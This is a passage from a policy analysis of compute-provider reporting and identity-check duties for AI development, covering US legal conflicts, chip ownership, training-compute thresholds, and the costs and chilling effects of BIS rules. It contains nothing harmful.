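Commerce could also cite IEEPA, the 1977 emergency law behind the proposal, which lets the president demand reports on transactions the law covers. But the Stored Communications Act's current ban on giving customer records to the government dates from 2001, and courts often favor a later, more specific law over an earlier, general one. The proposal never took effect, so no court had to decide which law prevails.

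BSA's argument is persuasive against the reports as BIS drafted them, but it applies less widely than it may first appear. The ban concerns disclosure, so it doesn't stop a provider from checking customers' identities or keeping records. A total number of customers, like the one in the proposal's annual certification, probably doesn't count as a record about any particular subscriber. The Act also covers only services offered to the public. Ordinary cloud services clearly qualify, but a company might argue that a cluster it built for a single developer under a private contract isn't covered.

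A more selective reporting scheme would have the same problem. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers could protect privacy by reporting only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government would receive far fewer names, but each report would still contain a customer's records and would need an exception. BSA preferred that customers notify the government themselves and that the provider only check that they had done so.

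Congress could resolve the conflict by adding an exception for AI reports, which a president can't do by executive order. In the meantime, the November 2026 rule may raise a similar question. An American cloud company that wants a licence to serve a Chinese customer in Malaysia will have to tell BIS who the customer is. Consent should be fairly easy to get, because the customer can't legally have the chips without the licence.

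## How much AI development would a provider rule cover?

Even if providers could identify every customer and lawfully report all of its computing, the government would learn about a developer only if the rule covered the owner of the chips the developer used and the developer's work was large enough to trigger a reporting duty. Three of the five developers with the most computing power work mostly on their own company's chips. Anthropic, one of the two that rent, trained most of the models it released in 2026 with less computation than the best-known reporting threshold.

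### Who rents and who owns

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The table gives its estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents almost everything |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
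| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents almost everything |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company, plus some rentals |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

These estimates total about 6.1 million, of which OpenAI and Anthropic account for 48%. Coverage therefore depends heavily on whether a rule counts a company's own chips. The 2024 federal proposal would have produced training reports on almost none of this compute, because it concerned foreign customers and all five developers are American or belong to American companies. A rule on every rental, whatever the customer's nationality, would cover roughly half, and extending it to companies' internal use would cover nearly all the rest.

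Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Other likely users include smaller developers and companies that run freely downloadable models or recommender systems. Much of the information collected under a provider rule with no size threshold would therefore be about work that has little to do with the most capable models.

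Chips can also switch from being used by their owner to being rented out. In 2026 SpaceX's AI lab agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for both. The chips stayed in place, but a rule that covered only rentals would have started to apply to them when Anthropic began renting them.

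Anthropic may go in the opposite direction. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that the company's filing to go public describes plans to set up its own data centres. So far it has bought little. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started.

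Those leases leave it unclear who the compute provider is. If the landlord runs the chips and rents out computing power, it is an ordinary provider with the usual records. If Anthropic leases a building or bare chips and runs the machines itself, the landlord may know little beyond the rent and the electricity bill.

### When the developer is its own provider

Heim and colleagues defined a provider as any organization that makes computing power available for AI, and they deliberately included companies such as Meta that mostly supply themselves. They wrote that a developer shouldn't be able to avoid the rules by labelling its use internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer. Under this approach, Google would record how many chips DeepMind used and for how long, as it does for an outside customer, and would report to the government when DeepMind crossed a threshold.

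Such reports would fill some of the largest gaps in public knowledge. The top of Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is 2.5 times the bottom, and for Meta's lab it is 2.7 times, compared with about 1.7 times for OpenAI. Google and Meta know how they divide their chips among AI research, recommender systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers, but outsiders can estimate only how many chips each company owns. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range of the five even though it owns its chips, because most of them are in two conspicuous data centres.

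Google owns DeepMind, so a report by Google about DeepMind is a company's report about itself. A regulator can compare the provider's records with the developer's when the two are separate companies.

Anthropic's share offering suggests how much a second set of disclosures can add. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had told US securities regulators that year. It counted 18 relationships. In four, both companies named each other. Only Anthropic named the other company in eight, only the other company named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two. A commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai appeared only in Akamai's filings. These gaps don't suggest that anyone hid anything, since companies have some freedom over which contracts they describe.

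A regulator has no such second record for Google and DeepMind. It could compare Google's statements with the records that sellers and power companies keep of its chip purchases and electricity use. Those records would help show whether Google had reported all its chips. They would not show whether 50,000 of those chips were being used to train a new model or to recommend YouTube videos, which is what a dishonest company would be most likely to lie about.

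### Providers beyond American reach

Nobody seems to have published the share of AI compute that foreign companies own, but other estimates put an upper limit on it. The five largest American owners held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, leaving 29% for everyone else. That 29% includes other American companies such as SpaceX, whose two Memphis sites held about 550,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 3% of the roughly 20 million that chip makers had sold worldwide. Foreign companies therefore owned at most about 26%, and probably less, since the 29% also includes CoreWeave and other American cloud companies.

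China may account for about half of that 26%. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is 14% of the world total. If that estimate includes the roughly 670,000 that Chinese companies rent abroad, subtracting them lowers the share to about 11%. These figures come from different sources and methods, so the percentages are rough.

Chip ownership is also an imperfect guide to which rules apply. The 2024 proposal left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so it would have missed some of the 71%. Export controls cover much more because they apply to the chip itself, whoever owns it. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and Taiwanese factories make them, but US export law still applies because it covers certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology. BIS could therefore require a licence in November 2026 from a Japanese data centre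 with a large Chinese tenant, even if the data centre had bought its chips from another Japanese company.

Epoch AI's ownership figures cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Only Huawei is foreign, so the US government has at least some legal hold over most of the world's AI chips. But it doesn't automatically learn how they are used. US law currently doesn't require a French provider with 40,000 Nvidia chips to report a French customer's training run. BIS could make such reports a condition of buying more chips, and a provider that wants next year's chips would have good reason to agree. A provider that is content with the chips it has would have less reason, and one that uses Huawei chips would have almost none. Customers who didn't want their training runs reported to the US government could move to those providers.

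### Most new Claude models fall below 10^26

A reporting rule also has to set a minimum size for the jobs it covers. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in both Biden's executive order and SB 1047. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added that outsiders had typically overestimated these models' training compute, and that some of the models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

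Anthropic clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong.

A duty to report each run above 10^26 would therefore have produced no reports on most of Anthropic's new models, even if everyone had measured perfectly and been completely honest. The government would also have learned very little from the absence of a report, which would have been equally consistent with a developer doing nothing of interest and a developer training one of the best models in the world.

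A threshold on the customer's total use would have the opposite problem. Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, perform:

1.19 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.8 × 10^20 operations a second

At this rate they perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. SB 1047's duty for providers depended on such a total, so Anthropic's larger providers would have had to assess the company almost immediately and then repeatedly. For most of Anthropic's models, they would have correctly concluded that it was not training a "covered model".

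Kaplan's word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have crossed the line, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. Nesov had previously guessed that the company's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and lowered that guess after the disclosure. A provider's billing records would have put a limit on such guesses, so the records can be useful even when no model crosses a reporting threshold.

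### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Algorithms keep improving, so 10^26 operations of training compute does not correspond to a fixed level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls to about a sixth each year, a faster decline than earlier estimates. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes old and new models hard to compare, so the paper combined many tests into a single scale of ability and used it to compare models of different dates.

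At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The table converts these figures into H100s rented for 90 days at $2 an hour each. Its last column uses an older estimate of threefold a year, cited by Scher and Thiergart.

| Time | Operations at sixfold gains | H100s for 90 days | Rental bill | Operations at threefold gains |
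|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 40,000 | $173 million | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6,700 | $29 million | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,100 | $4.8 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |

At sixfold gains, a well-funded start-up would be able to afford a project in two years that only a few companies can afford now. The cost could fall even faster, because Scher and Thiergart estimate that the hardware available for a given price improves about 1.3 times a year. They conclude that a monitoring scheme meant to detect a given level of ability must either expand its coverage over time or start with broad coverage.

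The sixfold figure may exaggerate how far the smaller runs catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements work best in large training runs. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might make training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. If a developer gains sixfold on its largest runs, another developer with a thirtieth of the compute may gain less. The two-year row is therefore less certain than the one-year row.

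Developers also tend to use efficiency gains to build better models rather than to save money. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, although data on private models are sparse after early 2025. If that trend continued, the largest runs would stay above a fixed compute threshold, while increasingly capable models would fall below it.

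California's legislature foresaw part of this. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), a law on AI developers, it acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be needed. It did not mention that a leading company might advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations.

### What counts as one training run?

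A threshold on each training run works best if a developer trains a model once, from start to finish, and then releases it, but developers increasingly work in other ways.

Fine-tuning starts with a finished model and trains it further. Suppose someone downloads a model that took 10^26 operations to train and adapts it with another 10^24. The provider has hosted a job at only 1% of the threshold, but the resulting model also builds on the computation used to train the original. The job would have fallen below even SB 1047's lower threshold for adapted models. To apply that threshold, a provider would also have needed to know which model the customer started with, which billing records don't show.

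A rule has to say whether the inference used to produce attempts during reinforcement learning counts as training, since it may make up most of the computation at that stage. Anthropic included reinforcement learning in its total, but another company could leave out the attempts and report a smaller number for the same work. A rule should not ignore this stage, which Kaplan describes as the one that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

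It is also hard to say when a training run ends. A developer may train a base model, release a version, train it for several more months and release another. If all earlier computation counts toward each release, later versions will eventually exceed the threshold after a small update, but a long project may never exceed it if the count restarts with each release.

Compute used for inference doesn't count towards a training threshold, even though it determines how many copies of a model can run at once and how long each can spend on a problem. It can also be unclear which company the inference should be attributed to. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this might add about 25% to OpenAI's compute. OpenAI doesn't control those machines, so a report on what OpenAI rents would leave them out.

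A large developer usually has several providers. Anthropic's minimum commitments are about $121 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $45 billion with Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google's share is the largest, at only 44% of the total. Anthropic has ordinary commercial reasons for this arrangement, but as a result no single provider can add up all the compute that went into a model. A regulator could do so only if it received records from every provider and could tell which ones concerned the same customer.

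### Can a better trigger solve this?

A law could let officials change its compute threshold. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, uses 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold" that a commission sets. A commission could update the threshold much faster than a legislature could pass a new law, but it would have to decide whether to raise or lower it.

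To track a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall by about a factor of six each year, so the number of customers above it could rise very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. If all of them were training models, they could support at most 400 runs of 10^26 operations at a time, since each run needs about 40,000 chips for 90 days. After two years, the threshold would be 2.8 × 10^24 operations, and the same chips could support about 14,400 runs. The real numbers would be far smaller, but they would grow in a similar way, and so would the cost of checking them.

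If the aim is to follow the most advanced developers, the threshold should rise as their training runs grow. This keeps the number of reports small, but the rule will stop covering a model that was alarming enough to report last year, even though it is no less dangerous. Setting the threshold would also require constant information from developers, since Kaplan's disclosure suggests that outsiders can misjudge where the frontier is.

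The initiative lists other tests besides the compute threshold, including spending more than $500 million a year on AI research and development. Better algorithms don't weaken a spending test the way they weaken a compute threshold. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, so the company would easily meet such a test whatever the size of its individual training runs. A provider can apply a version of this test to what it bills a customer, although it won't know what the customer spends elsewhere.

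A trigger based on cluster size would also avoid the need to count operations. A provider would identify and report any customer that controls more than a certain amount of linked computing power, whether the customer uses the chips for training, reinforcement learning or inference. BIS took this approach in November when it based its export threshold on computing capacity. The approach suits providers because they always know how much hardware a customer has rented.

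A rule based on cluster size needs the right threshold. SB 1047 set its threshold so high that its section on compute providers could miss a 90-day run of 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10,000 H100s would cover that run and much smaller ones, but it would also cover large online shops and scientific users. It would also go out of date as better algorithms reduced the number of chips a developer needs for a given model. And the government would learn that a customer had a large cluster, but not what the customer was building.

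The developer could supply some of the missing information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee AI agents. Providers could check the total compute a developer reports and, if they can classify workloads well, perhaps the rough split between training and inference.

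Partial coverage could still be useful. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company that wants to compete with the leading developers still needs enormous amounts of it. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN thought Anthropic's disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods might cut this to a third, so someone repeating the work would still need about 10^26. If these guesses are right, a threshold that misses most models might still cover the few that matter most.

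Covering only the largest runs could also give the government some warning. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model above the threshold, officials have some time to prepare before others can reproduce it with less compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the number of operations needed falls by a factor of ten in about 15 months. Officials lose this warning if the ability first appears below the threshold, which is more likely now that some models that advanced the frontier have used fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would restore some of the warning time, and each customer it added would still need about 4,000 H100s for 90 days, costing roughly $17 million.

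## How could these duties discourage AI work?

With lower thresholds and broader rules, a government learns about more developers, but more customers have to go through checks. If the checks cost too much or take too long, some useful projects will never start. A chilling effect is lawful investment or experimentation that does not happen because of a rule's cost, delay or uncertainty. The term doesn't cover effects the rules are meant to have, such as a hacker giving up on renting a server or a Chinese company losing chips that BIS wanted to deny it.

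Most of the warnings about chilling effects come from trade groups that opposed the 2024 proposal. Voci (2024) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include global cloud companies. BSA's members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) presents the views of web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, most of them small or medium-sized. Many of these groups' members would have had to pay for the checks. The Chamber and i2Coalition also both signed the joint letter from CCIA and others. But providers know their own sign-up systems better than BIS does, so their arguments deserve an answer.

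### Checking everyone to find the foreign customers

Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have had to question every customer to find the foreign ones. Commenters told BIS that providers normally ask for little more than an email address and a payment method. Providers would have needed new sign-up pages, people or contractors to examine documents, and secure storage for the records. They could have covered these costs by raising prices, or stopped serving customers who bring in too little to justify a check. A rule aimed at foreign hackers could therefore raise prices for an American student who rents one chip.

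BIS expected providers to match their checks to the risk. i2Coalition objected that the draft never said when a provider could believe a customer who claimed to be American. BIS could have solved this with a safe harbour, a clause that protects a provider from penalties if it relies on the customer's answer and has no reason to doubt it. This would have removed much of the cost of serving domestic customers, but a hacker could then have avoided the check by falsely claiming to be American.

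### What did BIS expect the checks to cost?

BIS estimated that the whole proposal would cost the industry between $276,633 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many providers the rule would cover or how many customers each would check. The table adds up BIS's figures for one provider that carries out every task.

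| Task | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rule and writing an identification program | $1,496 | $1,496 |
| Checking new customers (100 or 1,000 a year) | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Updating the program | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certifying it to Commerce | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Teaching foreign resellers about the rule | $2,093 | $2,093 |
| Handling reports from resellers and on AI training | $4,084 | $11,000 |
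| **Total** | **$18,168** | **$96,770** |

Each customer check comes to $39, which is 20 minutes of an operations manager's time at $118 an hour, including benefits and overheads.

The low estimate is hard to believe. It assumes that 20 providers each check 100 new accounts a year, or 2,000 accounts for the entire American cloud industry, including its largest companies. The high estimate assumes 1.8 million accounts, but spreads them across more than 1,800 companies, most of which probably don't rent out computing power. i2Coalition thought the affected providers were better described by a different census category, which has over 17,000 companies.

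BIS also counted only the time of managers and lawyers. It left out software, outside identity-checking services, data storage, customers' own time, and sales lost when customers give up halfway through the form.

As an alternative to the $39 figure, i2Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days on each customer review. Fenergo, the company behind the survey, sells customer-checking software to banks, so it benefits if existing checks look slow and expensive. The survey also seems to describe much more thorough checks than a cloud sign-up would need. Nearly all the banks had at least 500 employees on this work, and most handled between 2,000 and 4,000 cases a month. Even 500 employees handling 4,000 cases would complete only eight each a month. The survey is probably a better guide to the cost of investigating a foreign company's owners than of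 opening an ordinary account.

Even $39 would matter for small experiments, since it would add about 41% to the $96 bill for renting one H100 over a weekend. A bank-style review at $500 would cost about five times that bill. The proposal also covered free trials, which earn a provider nothing at first, so a foreign student or academic who wanted to try an idea on a few chips might no longer be offered one.

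### Why fixed costs hurt small providers

According to one i2Coalition member, a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and over $1 million just to set up an identification program. BIS estimated 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440. BIS estimated only the cost of designing the program, whereas i2Coalition was also concerned with rebuilding the sign-up system around it. The member is anonymous and its estimate has no breakdown, so it is weak evidence of what a typical company would pay. But BIS's figure is almost certainly too low for a company that has to build new software.

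Suppose, purely as an illustration, that compliance costs every provider $500,000 a year, whatever its size.

| Provider's annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $500,000 | 5% |
| $100 billion | $500,000 | 0.0005% |

The small provider can't easily raise its prices by 5%, because its large competitor has no reason to do the same. The small provider may have to accept a lower profit or leave the market. Start-ups and academics who rent from small providers would then have fewer providers to choose from, even if nobody checked their identity. In practice a large provider would pay more in total than a small one, since it has more customers to check, but legal advice and software cost nearly as much for 100 customers as for 10,000.

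Voci called the identity checks "cost prohibitive", particularly for small businesses and companies entering the market, and asked for lighter duties on smaller providers if Commerce kept the checks. BIS had considered exempting small companies but decided that hackers could use them to attack the wider network. That argument is reasonable for hacking, which may take only one server, but much weaker for AI oversight, because a provider with 200 chips can't host a frontier training run.

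Small providers could also share some of the cost. BIS would have let one provider adopt another's identification program, and a specialist contractor could build the software once and charge providers per check. Each provider would still have to connect the service to its own systems and decide how to handle doubtful customers.

### Waiting for an account

BIS asked whether providers should be allowed to give customers access before finishing the checks. BSA said they should, because a customer who has to wait for an American provider can open an account with a foreign one immediately.

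A delay matters most to people who rent a few chips for a short time. A foreign researcher with a conference deadline on Friday can't use an account that opens the following Monday, and a start-up may want to test ten ideas before deciding which one to fund properly. American customers would wait too if a provider couldn't tell that they were American. A developer renting 40,000 chips would hardly notice a week of identity checks, because negotiating the contract and preparing the machines take far longer.

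A provider could avoid much of the harm by giving new customers a small amount of computing power straight away and more once it had verified them. This would work well for AI oversight, since nobody can train a frontier model on eight chips during a three-day wait. It would work less well against hackers, who might need only an hour of provisional access. Voci cites an estimate from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread from the first machine they broke into.

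### Turning away doubtful customers

A provider that accepts the wrong customer may face a large fine, and in serious cases its staff could go to prison. If it turns away an honest customer, it loses only the profit from that customer. Providers therefore have a reason to refuse customers who are probably honest but hard to check.

Small customers would suffer most, as an invented example shows. Suppose a provider makes a 20% profit on every sale and expects to pay the maximum civil penalty, $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whenever the government catches a violation.

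| | Small customer | Large customer |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | $5,000 | $173 million |
| Profit | $1,000 | $34.6 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $250,000 | $346 million |
| Risk of a penalty at which the provider should refuse | 0.4% | 10% |

The provider would rationally turn away the small customer at a far lower level of suspicion than the large one. It can also afford to investigate the large customer until it resolves its doubts, but no investigation is worthwhile for a profit of $1,000. The people it turns away could include a researcher from a country with poor public records, a start-up with a complicated group of investors, or someone hiding their identity from a repressive government.

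Unclear standards make refusals more likely. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, a law firm's commentary, explains that Commerce could have found a program inadequate for the risks of a provider's business even if it met every specific requirement. A cautious provider would therefore do more than the text required.

The AI reporting requirement could have led to similar over-reporting. i2Coalition argued that the definition of a covered model was so vague that providers would have to report every foreign customer using any AI model. The government would then have received many useless reports, and foreign customers would have been reported for ordinary work.

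BSA wanted BIS to drop the criminal penalties because it expected them to reduce legitimate business. Since only wilful violations were crimes, an honest provider that kept good records would have had little reason to fear prison. But it could still have feared a fine, and the prospect of occasional fines below the maximum could be enough to make it prefer customers who raised no doubts. Clear standards would probably help more than lower fines, because a provider that knew which checks were enough could accept a doubtful customer after completing them.

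### Fear that confidential work will be reported

An AI developer may not want anyone to know that it has started a large training run. The date and size of the run could help a competitor guess when a new model will appear, and a list of past security incidents would embarrass almost any company. The 2024 form covered all of this. A developer that didn't trust the US government with the answers could withhold them from its provider, rent compute elsewhere or cancel the project.

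Foreign customers have more to worry about, since the rule applied to them and required reports to another country's government. CCIA and the other trade groups warned that customers might think American providers were collecting personal information to share with law enforcement. Voci was especially concerned about Europe, where some governments already wanted rules that would favour local cloud companies. New American reporting duties would give those governments another argument for such rules, and American providers could lose European customers who had nothing to do with AI.

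The effect could be smaller than these groups expected. European officials had already criticised American laws that let investigators demand data from cloud companies, yet many European customers still used those companies. Academics who intend to publish their work may also have less to keep secret than start-ups, though they might still object to a government recording their addresses and login times.

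A shorter reporting form would help. Voci wanted reports to cover only the amount of computing power and the type of hardware, leaving out training methods and security practices. BSA suggested that customers report directly to the government, so that they wouldn't have to explain their plans to a provider that might also be a competitor. BSA also wanted providers to keep identity records for 90 days instead of two years, because stored records attract thieves. Each change makes the rule easier to accept, but the government would learn less from a shorter form, and an investigator who discovers a problem after six months may find that the identity records have been deleted.

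### Moving to a provider outside the rule

All of these burdens give customers a reason to move to a provider that the rule doesn't cover. Before the AI reports existed, commenters had warned BIS that the government's proposed power to restrict accounts from particular countries would send business to foreign clouds. Feldgoise and Dohmen, who don't represent the industry, had the same worry about the AI reports.

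When a customer leaves, the government also loses information about that customer. The loss is worse if the customers with the most to hide leave first. Suppose 100 foreign developers rent from American companies, and ten of them are doing work the government would want to know about. If 20 leave, including eight of those ten, American providers lose a fifth of these customers, but the government loses information about four-fifths of the developers doing that work.

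Whether a customer would leave depends partly on its size. A customer that needs eight chips can find them in many countries, but one that needs 40,000 has far fewer choices, because foreign companies own at most about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and already use much of it. Moving a large project also means copying data, adapting software and waiting for space. A rule that affects only the largest customers would therefore probably drive away a smaller share of the customers it affects than a rule that affects everyone, although each departure would cost the provider much more.

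The effect also depends on what the rule covers. The 2024 proposal applied to American providers and their resellers, so a customer could escape it by choosing a foreign company with its own data centre. The customer might also have been able to use an American provider's foreign subsidiary, which the proposal left out, at least if the subsidiary wasn't reselling the parent's service. The November 2026 rule applies to the chips, whoever provides them, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by moving from an American provider in Malaysia to a Japanese one in Osaka. It can still use data centres inside the United States.

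Heim and colleagues thought their scheme would need support from many countries to stop AI work from moving to places with weaker oversight. Matching rules abroad would make leaving less attractive, but they take years to negotiate, and a country that wants to attract data centres has a reason not to adopt them.

The duties discourage AI research only when a project becomes smaller, is delayed or never happens because the alternative to an American provider is worse. If a start-up trains the same model in Frankfurt instead of Virginia, at the same price and on the same date, an American provider loses a sale but the experiment still takes place.

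### A licence application in 29.7 minutes

Licences impose a different set of burdens. In the Federal Register notice for its January 2026 rule, BIS estimates that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes. This is its standard figure for its general application form, not a separate estimate for AI chips. BIS expected the rule to bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of work. At 29.7 minutes each, 100 applications would take 49.5 hours, and BIS doesn't explain the difference in the notice.

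Filling in the form may take half an hour once the answers are ready, but it takes longer to collect the sales figures, lists of remote users and security descriptions that the rule requires, and to arrange the laboratory tests.

The figure also leaves out the wait for a decision and the risk of a refusal. A data centre operator can't promise chips to a customer until it knows whether it will receive them, and its lenders may not want to finance the building before then. This could cost the operator far more than the wages of the person who completes the form. BIS did not prepare an analysis of the effects on small companies, because the law exempted the rule from that requirement.

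One condition could directly restrict how developers share their models. If the recipient or one of its customers rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that they won't transfer the weights of models trained on those chips to anyone the licence application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. A Chinese start-up that trained a model on these chips and then published the weights would seem to break this condition. To avoid this, it might use other chips or keep the model private.

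On the whole, though, the January rule probably encouraged AI work, because even a slow and expensive application gave exporters a better chance than the earlier presumption of denial.

### Would a narrow rule avoid most of the harm?

Heim and colleagues expected their scheme to have little effect on competition because it would cover only providers with very large clusters and customers whose jobs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The argument is convincing for those customers, since even a thorough investigation would cost a tiny fraction of their computing bills. The rule would not apply to start-ups and academics who rent a few hundred chips.

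But the small number of frontier developers doesn't show that the burden of BIS's proposed identity checks was low, because the checks covered every foreign account and providers of every size. The proposed AI reports were aimed at fewer customers, but no fixed amount of computing power triggered them, so a provider couldn't tell in advance how many customers it would have to report.

The trade groups wanted something close to what Heim and colleagues had in mind. Voci suggested requiring reports only when a foreign customer uses a certain amount of computing power, such as 10^26 operations, on export-controlled chips within about three months. The time limit would exempt customers who reach that total slowly while doing other work. Voci also wanted to exclude fine-tuning. BSA supported a threshold of 10^26 as well. The groups' members would benefit from a rule that affects so few customers,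 but the suggestion also addresses most of their objections about cost. Its main drawback, as Anthropic's disclosure revealed, is that most of the company's new models would fall below the threshold.

The November 2026 rule falls somewhere in between. It targets only large customers tied to China and a few other places, not a French university with a small cluster. But a data centre has to ask its customers about their parent companies to find out whether any are Chinese. If BIS adds up the use of all tenants with these ties, the data centre will have to ask its small customers too, and will be back to checking everyone. Morrison Foerster advised data centres, cloud companies and chip designers to review their customer checks and contracts promptly.

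The rule has probably already affected some projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, though BIS presumably meant to stop some of it. The clearest risk to lawful work is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where a local start-up with no Chinese connections may have to wait for its provider to get a licence for new chips. That requirement has no minimum size, so Heim and colleagues' argument about very large customers does not apply to the start-up.

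## What evidence is there of a chilling effect?

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures how compute-provider duties affect AI investment or research. The literature consists mostly of designs for such duties, such as Egan and Heim's KYC scheme, and cost forecasts by BIS and the trade groups that opposed its 2024 proposal. The remaining evidence is indirect and includes reports of what companies did when US rules appeared or looked likely, and research on how firms responded to other kinds of regulation.

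### Why direct evidence is thin

Most of the rules never took effect. Commerce did not finalise the 2024 proposal, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the Trump administration declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A rule can discourage projects before it takes effect, but companies rarely announce the projects they decided not to start. Asking companies about these projects only partly solves the problem, since a company that opposes a rule has a reason to blame it for a project that would have failed anyway.

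The November 2026 rule did take effect, but it was only 16 days old on December 5. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had until February 17 to get a licence, so many had not yet had to turn customers away. Investment databases take months to show a change, and patents and scientific papers take longer. BIS's January 2026 rule is older, but it loosened controls, so it's a poor test for a chilling effect.

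### The AI Diffusion Rule

Nvidia's shares fell nearly 2% on the day in January 2025 when the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *Nvidia stock slides 2% amid new AI export limits* (Gülen, 2025). Nvidia called the rule "misguided", but its filing to the US securities regulator gave no financial warning. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's SEC Filing Highlights U.S. AI Diffusion Rule's Impact on B200, GB200* (2025) reports that the filing only named the company's newest products as affected. Nvidia either expected no large loss or couldn't yet estimate one.

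A 2% fall on one day is weak evidence. Economists who study such reactions subtract the movement of the whole market to find the "abnormal return". They also have to choose how many days to count. Measuring Nvidia's shares for two weeks after the Diffusion Rule would have been worse, because it would have included part of the market's reaction to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after people had read analyses of the model, and warns that even this short period contained other important news.

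If the rule had been holding projects back, orders and construction should have picked up faster than they otherwise would have after the administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce it. Nobody seems to have checked whether they did, or to have documented contracts that data centres dropped in January and revived in May. Demand for chips was growing so quickly that a modest recovery would have been hard to detect.

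### What companies did in November 2026

There is more evidence on the November 2026 rule, but some of the reactions began before BIS announced it on November 16. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reported on November 13 that lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia. Teoh's sources, banking executives, expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. YTL Power, whose parent company is an Nvidia cloud partner, lost about 5.5 billion ringgit that week, an eighth of its market value.

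Lenders and investors were expecting new controls, but investors were also trying to work out how much of YTL's business depended on Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips. Fear of losing that customer and fear of a new rule would both have lowered YTL Power's share price, and the price alone can't separate them.

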